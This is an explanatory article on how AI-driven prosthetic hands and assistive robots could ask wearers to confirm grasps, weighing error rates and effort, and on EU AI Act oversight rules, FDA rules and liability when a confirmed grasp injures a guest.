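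Wearers could also set preferences in advance, such as a maximum grip force or a rule to leave cup handles free. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robot arm helped them. All 17 settled on a level of assistance. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) extends the idea to what a robot does, how fast it moves and how much it talks while feeding or dressing someone. A preference takes no effort during the grasp, but it covers only what the wearer thought of beforehand.

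The user's signal could also come later, as a veto. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a feeding robot with a stop button. Eight people with motor impairments used the robot for 100 attempts. It succeeded 99 times and failed once because a participant pressed the button by accident, which shows that a veto can itself cause failures. Since no robot error caused a failure, the study provides little evidence about whether users would have stopped a dangerous movement in time.

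The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Effort for the user | Delay | Error it misses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm only uncertain choices | A signal for some grasps | Only when the hand asks | Confident mistakes | Robot arm that helps only when confident |
| Confirm only actions that are hard to reverse | A signal for risky grasps | Only when the hand asks | Dangers the hand doesn't recognise | No direct test found |
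| Set preferences in advance | Some work beforehand | None | Situations the user didn't foresee | Gopinath and colleagues, 17 people |
| Show every proposal before moving | A signal for every grasp | About 1.3 seconds to read and accept | Whatever the display leaves out | Karlsruhe hand, 20 able-bodied people |
| Allow a late veto | None unless something is wrong | None | Mistakes noticed too late, and missed signals | Feeding robot, 8 people with motor impairments |

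A display with more detail than the Karlsruhe hand's would probably take longer than 1.3 seconds to read.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

Asking only about uncertain choices sounds like the best compromise, because it saves the most effort where the AI is most reliable. A calculation shows what it costs. Suppose again that a wearer makes 200 grasps a day and the hand proposes the wrong grasp in 10 of them. The software is unsure about 30 proposals, six of which are wrong. It is confident about the other 170, four of which are wrong. The wearer catches 60% of the wrong proposals they get to see:

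| | Hand asks every time | Hand asks only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per day | 200 | 30 |
| Time spent answering, at 1.3 seconds each | 260 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Wrong proposals the wearer sees | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 6 | 3.6 |
| Wrong grasps that go ahead | 4 | 6.4 |

The wearer saves nearly four minutes a day but lets through 60% more wrong grasps. Even someone who caught every mistake at the confirmation step would miss the four that the hand made without confirmation.

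The software could have judged its own reliability correctly and still made these four mistakes. It was right in 166 of the 170 cases, or 97.6%, so a confidence of 97.6% would have been accurate. The designer could make the hand ask for confirmation whenever its confidence is below 99%, but then it would ask about many more grasps.

The problem gets worse when the software is overconfident. If the wearer visits a friend whose kitchen looks unlike the training data, the number of wrong proposals might rise from 10 to 40. If the software's confidence doesn't fall, the wearer may still be asked to confirm only 30 grasps, six of them wrong. They would then catch 3.6 of the 40 mistakes, and because the number of questions hasn't changed, they would have no warning that the hand has become unreliable. The yellow table result shows that a change of surroundings can make a good network fail completely,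 though Shi and colleagues do not report how confident the network was.

The software's confidence score may also measure whether a grip will hold rather than whether the wearer wants it. If the score is high for a grip on the handle, the software won't prompt for confirmation, even when the wearer wants to leave the handle free for a guest.

On the other hand, fewer questions may make people pay more attention. When the hand asks every time, one proposal in 20 is wrong. When it asks only if unsure, one in five is wrong, and Epping and colleagues found that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. If the wearer had stopped looking and caught only 20% of mistakes when asked every time, they would stop just two a day. Asking 30 times would then be better, provided it raised their catch rate to 60%. In general, selective questions catch more mistakes if

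share of mistakes the hand asks about × catch rate when it asks selectively > catch rate when it always asks

In the example, the hand prompts the wearer to confirm about 60% of its mistakes. If the wearer already catches 60% of mistakes when prompted every time, selective prompts can at best match that, and only if the wearer catches every mistake they are prompted about. Designers would therefore need to measure the wearer's catch rate under both constant and selective prompting, as well as how often the software is confident and wrong, before claiming that fewer prompts are safer.

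### Which grasps are worth a question?

The severity of a possible mistake is often a better reason to ask for confirmation than the software's uncertainty. If 5% of proposals are wrong and the wearer catches 60% of those, 3% of questions prevent a mistake. At 1.3 seconds per question, the wearer spends about 43 seconds answering questions for each mistake prevented. Asking is therefore worthwhile if a mistake would be worse for the wearer than losing 43 seconds, ignoring any good grasps they reject by accident.

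Dropping a sponge wastes only a few seconds, so the wearer shouldn't have to confirm that grasp. Spilling hot tea is far worse, even if nobody gets burned, so confirmation is worthwhile even when the software is confident. With four mistakes in 170 grasps, the wearer spends about a minute and a half answering questions for each mistake prevented, which is still less trouble than a spill. But if the wearer barely looks and catches only 5% of mistakes, the time per mistake prevented in the original example rises to nearly nine minutes, and even a question about tea may not be worth answering.

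The hand has to detect the risk, however, and a camera may identify a cup without detecting whether the tea in it is hot. Advance preferences can help, because the wearer can set the hand to require confirmation for every cup. This would be annoying with empty cups, but it doesn't depend on the software detecting the danger.

For most prosthetic hands, the evidence favours moving the confirmation step rather than keeping it for every grasp or removing it. The hand could grasp light, unbreakable objects automatically, as Shi and colleagues propose. With a full cup, a thin glass or another person's hand, it could form the grip, stop short of the object and wait for a signal to close. The wearer would see the planned position, but would still need a simple indication of how hard the hand will grip. A separate command to stop or open should work in both cases, with safeguards against spilling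 or dropping what the hand is carrying.

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this arrangement separately, and mostly on able-bodied people, so wearers would need to try it at home before anyone could confidently recommend it. Wearers should also be able to change it. For example, someone who has used the same mug every morning for a year might turn off the confirmation question for that mug, and turn it back on after a software update.

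## What does the law require, and who answers when a confirmed choice causes harm?

A manufacturer that stops asking users to confirm actions with a sponge, but still asks them to confirm actions with hot tea, must also comply with the law. In the European Union, the main rules on human oversight of AI are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. They apply only if a device is or contains an "AI system" and that system counts as "high-risk". A prosthetic hand might not meet either condition.

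### Is a prosthesis an AI system?

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt once it is in use, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

Rossi and colleagues, who described the robotic knee and ankle with three control layers, spent about ten hours in workshops comparing this definition with how engineers use the same words. They had no doubt that the prostheses are machine-based, have objectives and affect the physical world, but autonomy was harder to judge. The leg seems dependent to the wearer because it responds to their movements and generally doesn't start moving by itself, whereas an engineer would consider the two lower layers autonomous once someone has selected the task. Adaptation matters less,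 since under the definition a system *may* adapt but doesn't have to.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "infers". The Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as a program that detects ground contact when a signal passes a threshold set by the user. A program that has learned from recordings to tell walking from climbing stairs does infer. Rossi and colleagues leave open whether their prostheses are AI systems, but their reading suggests how each layer would fare by itself:

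| Layer | How it works | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | A fixed formula corrects the motor current | Outside the definition |
| Joint | A model fitted to data from healthy people sets the torque | Probably inside |
| Task, selected by hand | A person chooses "stairs" | No AI choice |
| Task, selected automatically | A trained classifier chooses "stairs" | Probably inside |

The "probably" is needed because the Commission's guidelines exempt simple prediction systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Rossi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't define "performance" or give a threshold. A classifier that distinguishes walking from using stairs might be simple enough to qualify, but its developers can't reliably find out.

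The same uncertainty affects prosthetic hands. The early camera hand that Castellini and colleagues described used hand-written rules, while later hands use trained networks. The wearer makes the same decision with either kind and can spill tea with either, but a hand with hand-written rules is more likely to fall outside the Act.

### When is it high-risk?

Article 6(1) of the Act sets two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an independent body. Rossi and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they write that an AI system used as a medical device will be high-risk.

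The second condition may exclude many prostheses. EU device law sorts products into classes by risk, and manufacturers do their own assessments for most devices in class I, the lowest class. Makers of powered prosthetic hands and knees have commonly sold them as class I devices, and software that drives a device takes the device's class. A hand that chooses its own grip could therefore be an AI system without being high-risk, and the Act's oversight requirements would then not apply to it. A robot arm controlled through brain implants is in a much higher class and would need independent assessment.

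The first condition changed in 2026, when the EU amended the Act. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A manufacturer that called automatic grip selection a convenience would find that hard to defend for a hand meant to carry hot drinks. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which may lead to clearer answers for manufacturers (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

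The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A device model already on the market by the later date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A prosthetic hand first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though a major software update might bring it under them.

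### Could medical devices still leave the AI Act?

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to simplify device law and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments did not include this exemption. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, succeeded in keeping both sets of rules.

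The proposal is still pending. Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

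The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same duty twice. Human oversight is unlikely to qualify because, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, current device law does not require it.

Assistive robots that are not medical devices may come under machinery law instead. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) finds that the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires people to be able to supervise autonomous machines and limits what machines may learn by themselves. Under the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

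### What Article 14 requires

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the overseers must be able to do. The second column applies them to a prosthetic hand:

| Overseers must be able to | On a prosthetic hand |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | The wearer knows that the hand often misjudges glass, and can see a grasp going wrong |
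| Remain aware of automation bias | The wearer has learned that people tend to stop checking a device that is usually right |
| Interpret its output correctly | The wearer knows that the word "cup" on the display tells them nothing about grip force |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The wearer can switch to manual control, choose another grip or undo a grasp |
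| Intervene or stop it in a safe state | The stop signal makes the hand hold the tea still, not let go of it |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires separate human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. A prosthetic hand that grasps automatically could comply if its wearer can override and stop it. The hand that Shi and colleagues tested would have difficulty complying because it had no command for opening, but the Act exempts systems built solely for research.

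A confirmation step alone is also not enough to comply. A wearer lacks one of the five abilities if they can accept or reject a grasp but can't stop the fingers afterwards, or if they have never learned what the display leaves out.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room to treat a sponge differently from tea. It sets no numerical standards, such as how many wrong grasps a wearer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. A manufacturer could measure how many deliberately introduced errors wearers catch and offer the results as evidence, but the Act does not require this.

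A European standard, EN 18229-1, is supposed to turn Article 14 into engineering practice. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, from the German technology association VDE, reported in February 2026 that the standard was still under development. The standard will cover logging, transparency and human oversight, including what the instructions for use should contain.

The AI Act requires manufacturers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little for a wearer who is tired and talking to a guest. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. If rejecting a grasp takes longer than accepting it, wearers have a reason to accept, even if the manual warns them about automation bias.

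### Who oversees a hand at home?

The Act divides its duties mainly between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. Article 3(4) excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a deployer, so a person who wears a prosthetic hand at home has none of a deployer's duties. The same person may be a deployer when using the hand for paid work, which would be odd because the hand replaces part of their body.

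According to VDE, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, and suspend use if risks arise. Hogan Lovells expects the deployer of a medical device to be a hospital or other health facility. That fits a robot arm in a rehabilitation ward or a prosthesis that a clinic is still fitting and testing, but once the wearer takes the prosthesis home, the clinic is hardly the one using it.

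At home, there may be no deployer. Imposing a hospital's duties on the wearer would make little sense, but someone still has to carry out some of them. A hospital would notice if one of its robots began to fail more often after an update and could take it out of use, but a wearer may notice only that the hand has been clumsy lately.

Article 14 lets a manufacturer build oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer, or combine the two. If a device has no deployer, nobody will carry out the measures left to one. The sensible reading is that the manufacturer of a high-risk prosthetic hand for home use has to build in everything oversight requires, including the stop signal, a display the wearer can understand and perhaps a warning when the hand's error rate rises. A manufacturer could exploit Article 14's reference to supplying the system "to the deployer", but the general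 requirement that people be able to oversee the system in use doesn't depend on there being a deployer.

Training has a similar gap. Under the amended Act, providers and deployers have a duty to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. A wearer operates the hand on their own behalf, so this duty probably doesn't cover them.

### The United States and technical standards

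The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no general rule equivalent to Article 14. It places external limb prosthetic components in its lowest risk class and exempts them from review before sale. The exemption doesn't cover a device whose technology is fundamentally different from that of devices already on the market. A manufacturer could argue either way about whether a prosthetic hand that chooses grips with a camera and a neural network is exempt.

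More complex arms get more scrutiny. In 2014, the FDA authorised the DEKA Arm, which can move several joints at once, and created a middle-risk category for such arms. Manufacturers in this category have to validate the software and analyse its hazards, among other things. For AI devices that need review, the FDA can also approve planned software changes in advance. This speeds up improvements, but each update may change which mistakes a wearer has to look for.

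Technical standards leave a gap too. IEC 80601-2-78, an international safety standard from 2019, covers medical robots that help with rehabilitation or compensate for lost function, such as exoskeletons. It excludes external limb prostheses and electric wheelchairs, so any requirements it sets for shared control don't apply to prosthetic hands. Artificial limbs have their own standard, ISO 22523, but it dates from 2006, well before prosthetic hands began using trained neural networks to choose grips.

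### A scalded guest

Suppose someone at home uses a prosthetic hand to pass a guest a cup of hot tea. The hand's AI proposes a grasp and the wearer confirms it. The cup slips, and the tea scalds the guest's arm. The manufacturer first sold the hand in the EU in 2027, and a clinic fitted it.

The guest could claim against the wearer for negligence. The details depend on national law, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for common EU rules on fault claims involving AI. In general, the guest would have to show that the wearer took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. Courts in common-law countries take a physical disability into account, so they would compare the wearer with a careful person who uses such a hand.

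Some US courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent. Looking at a display for a second before lifting hot tea is a small burden, so a wearer who didn't look could easily seem careless. But if the display showed only the word "cup", looking would not have prevented the harm. The wearer might also have been negligent before confirming. If the manual warned against carrying hot drinks over people, perhaps the wearer should have put the tea on the table and let the guest pick it up.

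The guest has a simpler claim against the manufacturer, and can bring it even though someone else owns the hand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong grasp does not prove a defect, since nobody can expect a prosthetic hand never to drop anything. Courts must also consider the product's foreseeable use. Since people often approve prompts out of habit, a manufacturer should foresee that wearers will confirm some bad grasps. A hand whose only protection against scalding is the wearer's confirmation may therefore be defective. No court appears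 to have decided such a case yet.

The Directive helps claimants whose cases involve complex technology. If the guest presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 14 could be one of these requirements for a high-risk hand, but not for this hand, because the high-risk duties don't start until August 2028.

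The clinic would answer mainly for its own mistakes, such as fitting the socket badly, setting the wrong muscle threshold or failing to pass on a warning. It could also take on a manufacturer's liability under the Directive if it substantially modified the hand outside the manufacturer's control. Adjusting settings within the intended range shouldn't count as a substantial modification.

The likely outcome therefore depends on why the cup slipped:

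| Cause | Wearer | Manufacturer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display clearly showed a bad grasp, and the wearer confirmed without looking | Probably negligent | Liable if the proposal or the lack of another safeguard was a defect | Probably not liable |
| The display showed only "cup", and the planned grip was too weak | Probably not negligent | Probably liable | Not liable unless it knew and gave no warning |
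| The clinic set the muscle threshold wrongly, so the hand opened by itself | Not negligent unless this had happened before | Liable only if the hand was also defective, for example because it accepted a dangerous setting | Probably negligent |
| The hand worked properly, but the wearer knocked the cup against the table | Probably negligent | Not liable | Not liable |

### Does the confirmation protect the manufacturer?

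In the first row of the table, both the wearer and the manufacturer may be responsible. The manufacturer might argue that the wearer approved the grasp and should bear at least part of the cost. Under the Directive, if a defect and a third party's conduct (here, the wearer's) together caused the injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the guest for all of it, though national law may let it recover a share from the wearer afterwards.

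If the tea scalds the wearer instead, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because the wearer was also at fault. The same careless confirmation can therefore leave an injured wearer with less compensation than an injured guest would get. Most spills from a prosthetic hand probably land on or near the person wearing it.

The wearer's confirmation may protect a manufacturer more in the United States, where many states let a jury divide the fault between the parties and require each to pay only its own share. If the jury assigned 60% of the fault to the wearer, the guest might recover only 40% of the damages from the manufacturer and have to pursue the wearer for the rest.

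### When the record blames the user

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

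A confirmation log could put a prosthesis wearer in this position. Suppose it reads "grasp proposed 16:02:11, accepted 16:02:12". The wearer may have tensed the muscle while turning to the guest, or may have seen a display that left out the grip force, so the entry doesn't prove a decision even though it looks like it does. The log also makes the wearer's part in the accident much easier to find than that of the engineer, who may have chosen a weak grip for cups two years earlier.

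This is a reason to keep better records, not to stop keeping them. Without any record, the guest and the wearer would struggle to show that the hand had proposed a bad grasp. A fair record would include:

- what the display showed, and for how long
- the planned grip and force, including anything the display left out
- the software's confidence in its choice
- any attempt to reject, change or stop the grasp, and how the hand responded
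- the software version and its known faults

With this information, a court could ask whether the wearer had a fair chance to notice the mistake. The record would also help a manufacturer whose prosthetic hand had clearly shown the danger. But it would reveal much about the wearer's private life, since a hand with a camera records what they touch all day. Keeping only the last few minutes before a drop or an emergency stop would limit what it reveals.

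### Should users still answer for what they confirm?

There is a good case that wearers should answer for harm caused by a choice they confirmed. If a guest is hurt by tea carried in a prosthetic hand, the guest had no say in how the tea reached them, while the wearer decided to carry it. Wearers would also have less reason to look before confirming if doing so never made them responsible. And it would be disrespectful to treat disabled people as if their decisions didn't count. Someone who pours tea carelessly with a natural hand has to answer for it, and most prosthesis wearers would presumably not want to be treated as less capable of responsibility than their guests.

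This argument supports holding wearers responsible for what they could decide. They can decide whether to use the hand for hot tea, whether to hold the cup over someone's lap, and whether to look at the display. They can't decide whether 4 newtons is enough for a wet cup unless the hand gives them that information. A wearer who confirms the grasp takes responsibility for the first three decisions, but the engineer remains responsible for the grip force.

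Wearers have less choice than drivers about relying on a machine they don't fully understand, which weakens the argument that they should accept the risk as drivers do. A driver who distrusts a car can take another one, but someone with no other usable hand can't avoid hot drinks, glass and other people for the rest of their life. Most drivers have also passed a test, and most countries require them to carry insurance. Holding wearers responsible for every failure they confirmed would give manufacturers an incentive to add more confirmations, including ones that nobody could answer sensibly.

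Owing the guest an explanation is also different from owing them money. The wearer might apologise, explain what happened and stop passing tea over people's laps, while the manufacturer pays because it designed the grip and can spread the cost across all the prosthetic hands it sells. If the wearer was careless, household liability insurance may cover their share, provided the policy doesn't exclude accidents with a powered device.
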